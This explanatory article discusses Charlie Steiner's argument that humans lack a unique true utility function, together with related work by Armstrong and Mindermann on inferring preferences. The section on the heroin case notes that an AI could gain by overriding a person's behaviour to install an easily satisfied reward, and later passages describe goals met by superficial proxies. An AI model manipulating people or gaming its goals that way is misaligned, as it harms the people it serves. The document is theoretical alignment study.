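# Charlie Steiner's "Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?"

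## What does the post mean by saying that humans aren't agents?

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI to infer what humans want, so that nobody has to write it down by hand. Charlie Steiner's *Humans aren't agents* (2019) argues that this inference has no single right answer. What a person seems to want depends on which environments a model of that person has to cover and how much physical detail the model contains, and no fact about the person makes one such model the true one.

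Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes about value learning independently. His essay criticizes the idea that a machine should consider many possible sets of values and weigh each by how likely it is. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested this in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. The idea is attractive because hand-written goals tend to fail, since small errors in them can lead to bad results, and because machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number.

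*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest version of value learning, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A reward function, its counterpart in reinforcement learning, scores actions taken in particular states. The difference matters little here, provided that either function may depend on the whole history. An AI that merely copied people could at best match them, but one that knew what they cared about could in principle pursue it better than they do. To learn what they care about, the AI has to know which parts of their behaviour express it and which parts are mistakes.

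The usual technical starting point is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function a person is pursuing from their observed behaviour. For any candidate reward function R, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the person would collect by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible ever after. The simplest kind of IRL assumes that the person acted optimally, so it accepts R only if, at every recorded step, Q(s, a) for the action taken is at least as high as Q(s, b) for every alternative action b. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that people do not pursue their goals optimally, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short, so nobody can simply program those errors into IRL.

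A common fix is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Better actions are then more likely but not certain, and a smaller β means a more erratic person. In an online exchange, Saarinen, a researcher on value learning, asked Steiner whether this kind of model still assumes an ultimate reward function and uses the error model to find it. It does, because the formula contains a single reward function, R, whatever the value of β, and Steiner disputes that this R exists.

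The argument also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing against a chess program expects it to save its queen because it "wants" to win, without thinking about the circuits. If that is all agency amounts to, then calling something an agent just means that such predictions work well for it. They might work well in some circumstances and badly in others.

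### From the thermostat to heroin

Steiner begins with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns the furnace on while the sensor reads below the set point. In an ordinary house, somebody could predict the device quite well without knowing its wiring, by saying that it wants the house at the set point. If the vents that lead upstairs were blocked, a person who wanted a warm house would unblock them. The thermostat would do nothing about the vents, and would behave as if it had only ever wanted the downstairs warm.

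Steiner thinks that anyone who knows all the physical facts about the thermostat and still asks which of the two things it really wanted has mistaken a property of the model for a property of the device. One can fix the model so that it predicts correctly with the vents open or shut, and fix it again for the next surprise. But every fix that brings in more environments also makes the model more concrete and less like a description of an agent. Eventually the model becomes something like "the thermostat wants to raise its output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial." By then the word "wants" adds nothing, and one might as well use physics.

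Scott Alexander made a similar argument earlier, in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His robot scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever it detects enough blue. An observer would say that it exists to rid the world of blue. Yet it fires uselessly at a blue hologram while ignoring the grey projector that produces it, and if someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, it shoots at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander concludes that the robot is just running its program, not minimising anything, and that any goal belonged to the people who built it. Steiner takes the milder position that talk about what the thermostat wants is a convenient fiction, useful as long as the vents stay open.

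One of Alexander's commenters raised an objection from control theory that applies to the thermostat at least as much as to the robot. The commenter said that a control system does have a goal, which is to keep some measured quantity at a reference value, and that it still has this goal when a strong disturbance makes it fail. If a candle is placed next to a thermostat, the room will cool while the sensor stays at the right temperature. So perhaps the thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at the set point. That is a better description than "a warm house", and it still fits when the vents are blocked. But if the output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a furnace, the device will go on chilling a cold room indefinitely, and we have to describe it in terms of signals and voltages after all.

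The post then turns to people, with Steiner as the example. In the environment where humans evolved, Steiner would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If the environment also contains Doritos, Steiner eats those. To cover both situations, the model has to become more concrete, something like "Charlie wants to eat things that taste good". If heroin is pumped into Steiner's brain, Steiner behaves like someone who wants more heroin, and predicting that means talking about anatomy and chemistry rather than tastes.

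Steiner thinks the fruit model failed because someone changed the environment and took the model outside its domain of validity, a physicist's phrase for the range in which an approximation holds. He rejects the explanation most readers will want to give, that good taste was the real desire all along, fruit was just the closest thing available, and Doritos satisfy a person's true values better than wild berries do. By that reasoning, if the model that covers more environments is always the truer account of what a person wants, heroin is a deeper desire than either food, unless there is some reason to stop before heroin.

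There might be such a reason. Heroin changes the person, whereas blocking the vents leaves the thermostat unchanged, so the heroin case isn't just the same creature in new surroundings. Most people would say that the earlier desires are the person's own and the later ones are damage. But calling them damage requires a judgment about which brain states should count, and an AI that only watches behaviour can't get that judgment from what it observes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had by then proved a similar mathematical result, that behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

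For a given set of environments that a model must cover, and a given level of detail at which it describes a person, there may well be a best way to attribute desires to that person. But the instruction "assume humans are agents and infer their values" makes sense only if the best attribution is the same for every choice of environments and level of detail, or if something about the person determines which choice to use. The fruit and Doritos examples rule out the first possibility. Steiner doesn't disprove the second, but the examples make it hard to see what could determine the choice, and they leave the burden of proof on anyone who thinks something does.

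### What the claim leaves alone

The title is much stronger than the thesis. In the comments, Steiner says that humans do want things in the usual sense, where saying so picks out a useful class of models for predicting them. But they don't "Really Want" things, because that would take a "unique, privileged function from a physical state of the human to the things Wanted". Later in 2019, in *The AI is the model*, Steiner restated the point by saying that there is no One True Utility Function to assign to the collections of atoms we call humans, and no One True Level of Abstraction at which to view them.

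Some levels of description are still better than others. One reply in the thread discusses whether our true values might be most naturally described in terms of chemistry. If God had ordained some true values, according to the reply, he could have put them at any level. But if the aim is to generalise from how people talk about "our values" in everyday life, a generalisation that is simple in chemical terms is almost certainly a bad one. Ordinary usage therefore rules out many levels, but leaves more than one.

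The claim is also different from the more familiar complaint that people have no utility function because their choices contradict one another. A comment under *What is ambitious value learning?* answers that complaint by ranking all the sequences of actions a person could perform and finding a utility function for which the best one is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does, however inconsistent the person's actual conduct. This doesn't answer Steiner, who can ask where the ranking comes from. Another participant in that discussion raised a similar objection, that the "best" sequence assumes a standard nobody knows how to specify. The reply was that there is in principle some best way to decide these things, though it may depend on our own judgement. That view is coherent, but it makes the utility function something that human judgement has to construct, which doesn't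 help a program that tries to discover the function in behaviour.

This is why Steiner describes successful value learning as learning to tell a story about humans that features beliefs and desires and can guide the AI's plans. Since that sort of story isn't the only correct one, the AI may have to learn from people how they model each other. Steiner ends by warning that even a well-learned story could fail once a powerful optimiser relies on it.

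### Objections from the comments

The longest exchange under *Humans aren't agents* begins with a commenter's argument that anyone who wants something from an AI is an agent with respect to that thing, and that someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to build the AI or to refrain from building it. The commenter added that a good theory of human beings should be able to predict that people would come up with that theory. By the commenter's reasoning, people who only responded to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, and a model of humans as elaborate thermostats would not predict that a human would publish an essay defending that model. The commenter thought that a model rich enough to pass this test would treat at least some humans as agents.

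Steiner answered with two models that might predict what people say about their wants without representing those wants. The first is a microscopic physical simulation, which would reproduce the essay, including its typing errors, without using the concept of desire. The commenter agreed that this would work with enough computing power, but pointed out that no human could use physics to predict that humans would invent physics. The second model has psychological parts, but several of them share the role that "wants" play in an ordinary agent model, and they conflict or reinforce one another depending on the context. This model could reproduce everything a person says about wanting, even though no part of it would represent what the person wants.

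The commenter doubted that this would work for predicting someone cleverer than the predictor, and gave chess as an example. Anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen opponent, without being able to predict any of his moves. That prediction takes very little effort with the intentional stance. Without statistics about past games, a model made of psychological parts would have to play chess as well as Kasparov does to predict the winner.

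This does narrow the claim. A predictor with limited computing power has to describe people in terms of their goals, and any realistic AI has limited computing power, though the commenter said that an AI might not need the stance the way humans do. But more than one such description can fit. "Kasparov wants to win" predicts the result, and so does "Kasparov wants to stay champion" or "Kasparov wants the prize money", because at an ordinary chessboard all of these lead to the same play. They would stop predicting the same play if somebody offered Kasparov a large sum to lose, which is the same problem as in the blocked vents example. By the end, the commenter agreed that one can't infer a "platonic Want" directly from a physical state, at least not without a lot more psychology and philosophy.

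The commenter also gave a more philosophical version as a short dialogue. A says that humans aren't agents and that it would be bad to build an AI that assumes they are. B asks what "bad" means. A explains it in terms of what the agents concerned collectively want, but has no answer when B asks what "want" means. The commenter is suggesting that we can't discuss what AI we *should* build without relying on some notion of wanting.

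In Steiner's rewrite of A's part, "bad" means bad according to what A ordinarily and contingently wants, based on how A currently models A. A can use the word without appealing to anything deeper, so someone can object to an AI project without first having a theory of their own True Values, just as they can object to a meal.

B then offers what is probably the best defense of true values. If A has a current model of A, isn't that the privileged one, which the AI could find and read A's wants from? Steiner's A replies that there are several such models, all vague and fallible, so the result won't be truly unique. A adds that getting an AI to understand people on their own terms raises difficulties that make no sense if the AI only has to translate a ready-made Want into its own vocabulary. A's example comes from Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), which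 compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split. Past the junction, it doesn't help to ask which train we had Really Wanted. B replies that A will eventually take one of the lines, and that this will show what A wanted. A answers that "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" is no use to somebody who is still deciding.

The commenter accepted most of this and began treating the remaining problems as engineering problems. If wants change over time, a model of them can include a time parameter, and the AI can serve the present ones. If people have several models of themselves, some are better than others, and in practice the brain must weigh them against each other somehow. Perhaps an algorithm could replace that weighing. Or perhaps the weighing does something messy and important, in which case the top priority for value learning is to find out what it does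 and "form moral opinions about it". Fallibility may be acceptable too, since the AI only has to do much better than well-meaning people would without it. The commenter did see one serious difficulty, that every model of wanting applies only within a limited range.

I think this reply does the most damage to the claim, because it makes it much less discouraging. If the reply is right, there is no unique answer until someone chooses a procedure for combining the candidates, and people choose procedures all the time. But the phrase about moral opinions still contains Steiner's point. Once researchers have found the brain's weighing mechanism, they have to decide whether to endorse what it does, and knowing how it works doesn't settle that.

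Another commenter objected that the thermostat analogy leaves out the part of a person that matters most, because humans can introspect on what they want and a thermostat cannot. The comment quotes a 2011 exchange under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. Wei Dai had imagined a robot that pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and prefers fewer blue ones, and had asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a flat grid. The user steven0461 replied that the robot certainly doesn't care about the question, but humans do because they have extra structure, and we can put the question to that structure. Asked about some bizarre revision of physics, steven0461 would say that they had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of themselves. Wei Dai summed this up by saying that our actual values come from our being philosophers, not from our being consequentialists.

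Steiner mostly agreed, but said that introspection is good at producing talk and much worse at producing a utility function over states of the universe. Steiner added that there is no separate organ of introspection, no "orb inside our skulls", for an AI to consult, and that dividing a mind into the part that introspects and the rest is another abstraction with its own free parameters. The commenter answered that talk about hypothetical choices shouldn't be much harder to learn from than actual choices, since both are about equally far from a utility function. Steiner hoped so, but thought that learning from talk would require a joint model of what people say and what they do, parts of which Steiner didn't yet understand.

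The 2011 thread already included a case that is awkward for the introspective view. In it, the robot has a speech module. When someone asks what it wants, it gives a thoughtful answer about deferring to a wiser version of itself, then goes straight back to zapping blue. Whether the speech or the zapping expresses its values again depends on which part of the system we count. The case is less stark with people, because what they say usually has some influence on what they do, but addicts who sincerely say they want to stop but keep using are not rare.

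Introspection does change the heroin example, because a person can disown the craving, and a value learner that listened would have evidence missing from any record of injections. The objection therefore defeats any version of Steiner's argument that relies on behaviour alone. But introspection doesn't supply the unique answer, because considered opinions also depend on circumstances. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant identified with reflective life goals far more than with anything that behaviour in different environments would reveal. Others pointed out that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A, and never hears B, may end up with different goals from someone who hears only B. The first participant agreed, and could only hope that the order of arguments would rarely change anything very important.

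## How does the argument compare with Stuart Armstrong's work?

Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved a version of what Steiner argues from examples in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). In 2019, Armstrong drew up a plan for building an AI that could serve people's preferences despite this result. The proof leaves open whether there is a right answer about people's preferences that the AI can't find, but Steiner denies that there is one.

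### Every reward function fits

The proof splits a person into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule giving the person's action in every state. The planner includes everything involved in turning wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation of a person with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

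Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π (Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents"). To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

To take an example that isn't in the paper, suppose a person chooses once between chips and fruit, and takes the chips. At least three pairs fit:

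| What the person wants | Reward for chips | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Fruit | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Takes chips whatever the rewards are |

Now an AI has to choose a snack for this person. Its regret is the reward the person could have had minus the reward they got. If it serves chips when the person wanted fruit, or fruit when they wanted chips, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the worst possible. If it flips a coin, the expected reward is 0 in either case, so the regret is 1. No other rule has a better worst case, because serving chips with probability q gives a regret of 2(1 − q) if the person wanted chips and 2q if they wanted fruit, and the larger of these is at least 1. Letting the person choose doesn't help, since they will take the chips.

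The same bound holds in general. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann took this from a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved about AIs whose reward signal is corrupted. The theorem applies because seeing someone's preferences only through an unknown planner is formally the same problem.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

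Hardly anyone would take the second row of the table seriously, and the natural response is that it's a needlessly complicated story. Perhaps the AI should just prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and construct three absurd pairs that do very well by this measure:

- The indifferent planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person has no preferences.
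- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. This person wants only to do exactly what they do.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the previous one with its sign reversed. This person dislikes everything they do, and does it anyway.

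The three absurd pairs are simple because each can be built in two short steps from the simplest pair that fits the person. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces π, which takes very little extra code, and building any of the absurd pairs from π takes very little more. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The theorem covers only programming languages in which these steps are short, because somebody could rig a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol "0".

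A second result is that reversed preferences can explain the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so any pair that fits has a mirror image that also fits and is only a couple of minus signs longer. For example, if the right account of someone is that they love their family and sometimes forget a birthday, an account of about the same length is that they want their family to be miserable and nearly always fail, except when they forget a birthday.

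Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids that use one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

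Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this informally, because anyone who could define "sensible" formally would have nearly solved the problem. One argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair would have to capture the size of the effect for each. They also point out that people have tried for thousands of years to define rationality without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into preferences.

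A critic on LessWrong replied that a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which is also complex. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for π might contain that planner and reward, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer. The critic added that the same reasoning would show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. Armstrong conceded that this half of the argument has much less formal support. But he thought the sensible pair must contain extra information about how far the person falls short in each situation, and nobody has found a simple way to compute that from behaviour.

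The critic has a point about the conjecture, but the mirror-image result doesn't depend on it. That result has its own weakness. A simplicity prior normally halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, so if a pair and its mirror image differed by ten bits, the shorter one would be about a thousand times more probable. The theorem limits the size of the difference but doesn't show which of the two is shorter. An AI that relied on simplicity might get the sign right, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

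### What assumptions can buy

People regularly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a preference and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is "People usually take what they like better", which rules out the second row of the table.

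IRL can work very well with a good assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption here, that drivers mostly know how they want to get home, is reasonable. If the assumption is wrong, the output doesn't reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that IRL still returns a definite reward function, which need not be the person's own.

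Even with the right planner, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for a planner much like the Boltzmann one. Unlimited data determine the reward function only up to a term Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state and β here is the discount on future rewards. For example, nobody could detect a bonus for being in the kitchen that exactly cancelled a penalty for going there. This ambiguity is far smaller than the one in Theorem 1, because in the environment where the data came from, the same behaviour is best under all the remaining reward functions.

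*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows how to act well. A learner chooses actions, receives rewards from a fixed true function R\*, and gradually improves. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer R\*. How much of R\* the predictor can recover depends on how the learner learns.

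The first kind of learner has an average regret per step that shrinks towards zero. The predictor can find the best action by guessing that it's whatever the learner did last. When there is only one state, if the learner's total regret after T steps is at most f(T), the predictor's is at most 1 + f(T). But the predictor can't recover the rest of R\*. Someone who takes chips every day might care nothing for fruit or might like it exactly as much as chips, and in one of those cases the predictor's total error will grow in proportion to T.

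The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that converge on the truth. It keeps taking worse options at predictable rates, from which the predictor can infer the gaps between rewards. When there is one state, the gap between the rewards of two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β, which measures how reliably the learner picks the better option. If somebody chooses chips over fruit three times out of four, chips are worth about 1.1 more than fruit when β is 1, and about 0.55 more when β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner learns fast enough and keeps trying every option, the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero, once the sum of the rewards is fixed to remove an arbitrary constant. With several states, they prove a similar result that gives more weight to the states the learner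 visits often. They leave open whether any algorithm can match this learner's eventual choice probabilities with a comparable guarantee.

The calculation requires a known β that isn't negative. If β were −1, the same frequencies would mean that the person prefers fruit by 1.1, which is the mirror-image pair again. So the new results also depend on a normative assumption, though hardly anyone would object to this one. They depend, too, on the assumptions that R\* exists and even that the learner receives it as feedback, so they don't bear on Steiner's claim that people have no such function.

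Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, found a different gap, which remains even if the agent chooses optimally and the observer can see the rewards. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and two different causal models of the patient fit everything the observer has seen. The patient then starts taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. With the first model, the AI expects the treatments to score 0.2 and 0.8, and with the second, 0.8 and 0.4. The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, because its behaviour in the old environment didn't show what it believed about the new one.

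### No way to find the answer, or no answer

Theorem 1 shows that the right planner and reward can't be worked out from behaviour, though a right pair may still exist. Similarly, nobody can tell from the number 10 which two numbers were added to get it, even if there were two definite numbers. In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner makes the stronger claim that, roughly, there is no right pair. In the analogy, nobody added anything to get 10, and we can split it in many ways, some more useful than others. If neuroscientists found a reward function written down somewhere in the brain, they would have the information that behaviour can't supply, and they would have shown Steiner to be wrong.

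The two arguments also treat environments differently. The wants we attribute to Steiner's thermostat seem to depend on which environments the model covers. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers every state from the start, including those in which someone has drugged or manipulated the person, and the ambiguity remains. An appendix to their paper discusses a case very like Steiner's heroin example, in which an AI can leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that they act as if maximising a new reward function. One planner-reward pair that fits describes a rational person who really does want the new thing once overridden. Another describes a person whose preferences never changed and whose behaviour no longer serves them. Most people would choose the second description, but both fit the same policy.

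The choice matters because an AI that gives the first description even a small probability may gain by overriding the person and picking a new reward function that is very easy to satisfy. If the person is less than fully rational, the AI gains anyway by turning them into a perfect maximiser of their original reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism cannot yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

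The paper comes closest to Steiner in its section on human judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they give evidence that those judgements vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions also affects how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition reflects the person who made it, including their culture and how the issue was presented to them. That makes it hard to see what a uniquely right decomposition would be. In the later discussion with the critic, Armstrong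 went further and said that treating someone as a planner and a reward is basically a case of the intentional stance, and that the split isn't a natural fact about the world.

### Armstrong's plan to construct a utility function

If behaviour isn't enough, an AI could look at how people produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read the program she was running, we might see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to predict the winner. But we would still have to know that the variable labelled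 as her chance of winning really meant that, which is the symbol grounding problem.

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda develops this idea. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison of two situations along one axis within a person's own mental model, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Partial preferences are features of brain processes, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling them preferences is a normative assumption that no fact about the world requires.

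A person has only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI has to work out what they would think if asked a question. Questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, so Armstrong restricts the AI to one-step hypotheticals, which are short enough not to steer the person's answer. The AI weights each partial preference by its intensity and gives less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to cover all possible worlds, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, raise or lower the weights of the others, and some can change how the AI combines preferences.

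In the snack example, suppose the person prefers the taste of chips with weight 3 and the healthiness of fruit with weight 2 (the numbers are invented). They also wish they cared less about taste. If that wish halves the weight on taste, fruit wins by 2 to 1.5, but if it cuts the weight by only a quarter, chips win by 2.25 to 2. Nothing about the person determines how much such a wish should count. Armstrong accepts that there are many free choices like this, and hopes they won't matter much as long as every version avoids disasters. He expects strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, to keep the sum from favoring the worst outcomes.

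The result is a utility function, even though people don't have one. Armstrong's main reason for using one is that utility functions tend to be stable under self-modification. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather start with something stable than let an unstable mix of preferences drift until it settles. Because the function is meant to represent the actual person, it leaves out preferences based on factual mistakes but keeps bad ones, such as selfish preferences.

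One commenter doubted that the extension to all possible worlds could work. They valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and didn't see how standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that standard machine learning couldn't solve it yet.

### Steiner's reply

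Steiner commented that Armstrong could go further. He said that the utility function is in the AI's model of the human, not in the human, and that once someone has specified the model and the learning procedure, there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. It can only do its best to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong answered that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising or constructing the utility function rather than learning it.

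So they agree on the main point. When Steiner worried about having to tell people that humans have no actual preferences, Armstrong suggested saying that they have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. They may still disagree slightly about whether people have actual preferences that are merely inconsistent. Armstrong thinks the partial preferences are already in people's heads and the construction starts when the AI combines them, whereas for Steiner, deciding that some pattern in a brain is a comparison between being rich and being poor is already part of the modelling.

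Steiner then wrote a longer response, saying he liked the plan better than most but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps by hand before much bigger models with almost no hand-designed features outperformed their work. A reader replied that people might not be able to understand a large learned model of their own preferences, which would make it harder for them to accept. Armstrong said elsewhere that, given the right data, the methods that recognise pictures of cats might well learn how people understand one another, but he didn't think they would determine what people want in strange situations where their preferences are undefined.

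Steiner also objected to the plan's reliance on meta-preferences, meaning what people say about how to combine their preferences, because people often say things about this that would be disastrous for an AI to act on. Someone might sincerely say that a simple moral principle should override everything else, without having thought through where it leads. Steiner thought the plan needed these statements because it has no explicit model of the person that could keep the answers consistent. Instead, people answer each question in isolation, without considering their other answers. He also suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in the first step, because extracting a partial preference and the mental model it belongs to might already require an AI to understand people in terms of beliefs and desires, much as they understand each other.

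## What should an AI learn instead of a hidden utility function?

Steiner's answer in *Humans aren't agents*, given in a single paragraph, is that an AI may have to learn from people how they describe one another. He explored what this would involve in several posts later in 2019. He calls the ability to model people as people do, in terms of beliefs and desires, the artificial intentional stance, after Dennett's term.

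### Why a model of the person isn't enough

Suppose we want an AI to learn that someone wants to eat a strawberry. The obvious design starts with the model of the world that best predicts the AI's observations, which Steiner calls the AI's native ontology. This model might consist of particles, or of things humans have no words for. The programmers then add a rule that one object in the model, the person, is an agent with desires.

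The person wants to *eat* a *strawberry*, not anything in the native ontology. People eat for human reasons and with human abilities, and a strawberry here is something a person can buy, pick or put in their mouth. If the AI describes the person at the human level, it has to describe the strawberry and the eating at that level too, which is why Steiner calls the intentional stance "infectious". He compares this to the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, the actions that our surroundings offer us. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, but an experienced thief may see it as something to get past. The AI therefore needs to model the whole world in terms of what it offers the person.

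Steiner thinks cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes this model for granted. CIRL treats value learning as a game in which a person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The AI has to infer it from what the person does, which gives it a reason to ask or defer when it's unsure. The programmers decide in advance how the person's behaviour depends on the reward. But the whole universe produces the AI's inputs. If the inputs come from a keyboard, for example, the causes of each keystroke include the typist, their spelling checker and the colleague who told them what to write. An AI that can model only part of the universe might settle on a part that isn't a person and cooperate with that.

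This is hardly a problem for a simple robot, because its designers can tell it which signals come from its owner and it will never model much else. But an AI that can model more of the world than just one human needs some way to recognise the human-sized agents in its model, which CIRL assumed it could do.

### Why prediction alone won't produce it

Rewarding accurate predictions is the usual way to improve a model of the world, but the model that predicts best is the native ontology, and the artificial intentional stance has to be different from it. In his response to Armstrong's plan, Steiner said that human values appear only in a narrow zone of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. An AI rewarded only for prediction will tend to model people at a level below this zone, since a more physical model can capture details that a psychological one misses. With enough data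 and computing power, it might predict someone's trip to the fridge from their blood sugar and nerve signals, without using the idea that they want a snack.

Steiner doubts that limiting the AI's computing power would be enough, although predicting people from their goals does take little computation, as the Kasparov example showed. The psychological models people use have changed over history, so efficiency doesn't single out one of them, and an AI that looked for its own efficient description might find an inhuman one. It would need information from humans about humans, with enough detail to capture our complicated stories about each other but not so much that the beliefs and desires disappear.

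Even a good model of people has no effect if the AI doesn't use it to plan. Steiner says the rest of the AI must be able to access and use "what the humans want". Programmers could arrange this directly if they knew where and in what format the model stored this information, or indirectly through questions and examples.

### Why not extract the values and hand them over?

Steiner began with a convenient picture but gave it up in *The AI is the model*. In that picture, the AI would study people, produce a utility function, and pass it to a separate planning program that needed to know nothing about people.

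One reason is that the function, written as a table of scores for the real world, would be too large for anyone to build or use. People care about how things happen and how long they last, so the function has to score whole histories of the world. A hiker who wants to climb a mountain doesn't want a helicopter to drop them at the top, even if the final state is the same. Even a toy world with ten yes-or-no facts, recorded at ten moments, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰.

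A utility function could be a program rather than a table, scoring any history much as a chess program evaluates positions it has never seen. But this program would have to find the people in the history, along with their gyms and friendships, and work out what they wanted. It would therefore have to contain the artificial intentional stance, and Steiner concludes that a version compact enough to use would be more or less the entire AI. The planning part would have to use it constantly, and if engineers trained the two together, each would adapt to the other until they were hard to separate.

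His other reason is that an AI might learn things from people that should change how it handles everything else it knows about their values, or even which decision theory it uses. Describing these as preferences about the AI's own code would put a specification of the whole AI inside the supposedly simple object called "preferences".

This conflicts with Armstrong's aim of a utility function that stays stable when the AI modifies itself. An AI can copy a separate function unchanged into its successor. If its values are part of how it perceives and plans, improving either might alter them, and Steiner's post doesn't suggest another source of stability. But Armstrong's function would also be only as stable as the model used to interpret its terms. If a new version of the AI has a different idea of what counts as a person, the same formula will produce different recommendations.

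Current practice fits Steiner's picture fairly well. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's choices between outputs, then trains a language model to score well on it. The reward model is separate from the language model and manageable in size, so it is possible to build a separate model of preferences for narrow purposes. But it scores replies, not histories of the world, and the finished chatbot normally runs without it. Whatever the chatbot has learned about people's preferences is in the same network that writes its answers.

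### Giving the AI its goals in plain language

Everyday language already describes people at the level Steiner wants, so he also considered having an AI learn the artificial intentional stance from it. He hoped this would keep the AI from learning what he called alien concepts. An image classifier might learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, which works on the training pictures but fails on a hairless dog or a fur coat. An AI could similarly learn "human values" from superficial features that happen to fit its examples.

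Steiner's scheme uses one internal representation for both language and the world. The AI learns to compress observations and sentences into this representation and to reconstruct them from it. It also practises translating between observations and sentences, using situations described in words. Because it can learn a lot from text and observations separately, it needs fewer of these matched examples. The words have to correspond to the AI's lasting model of the world, not to its raw camera input. Otherwise a photograph of a safe cat would satisfy the goal "the cat is safe".

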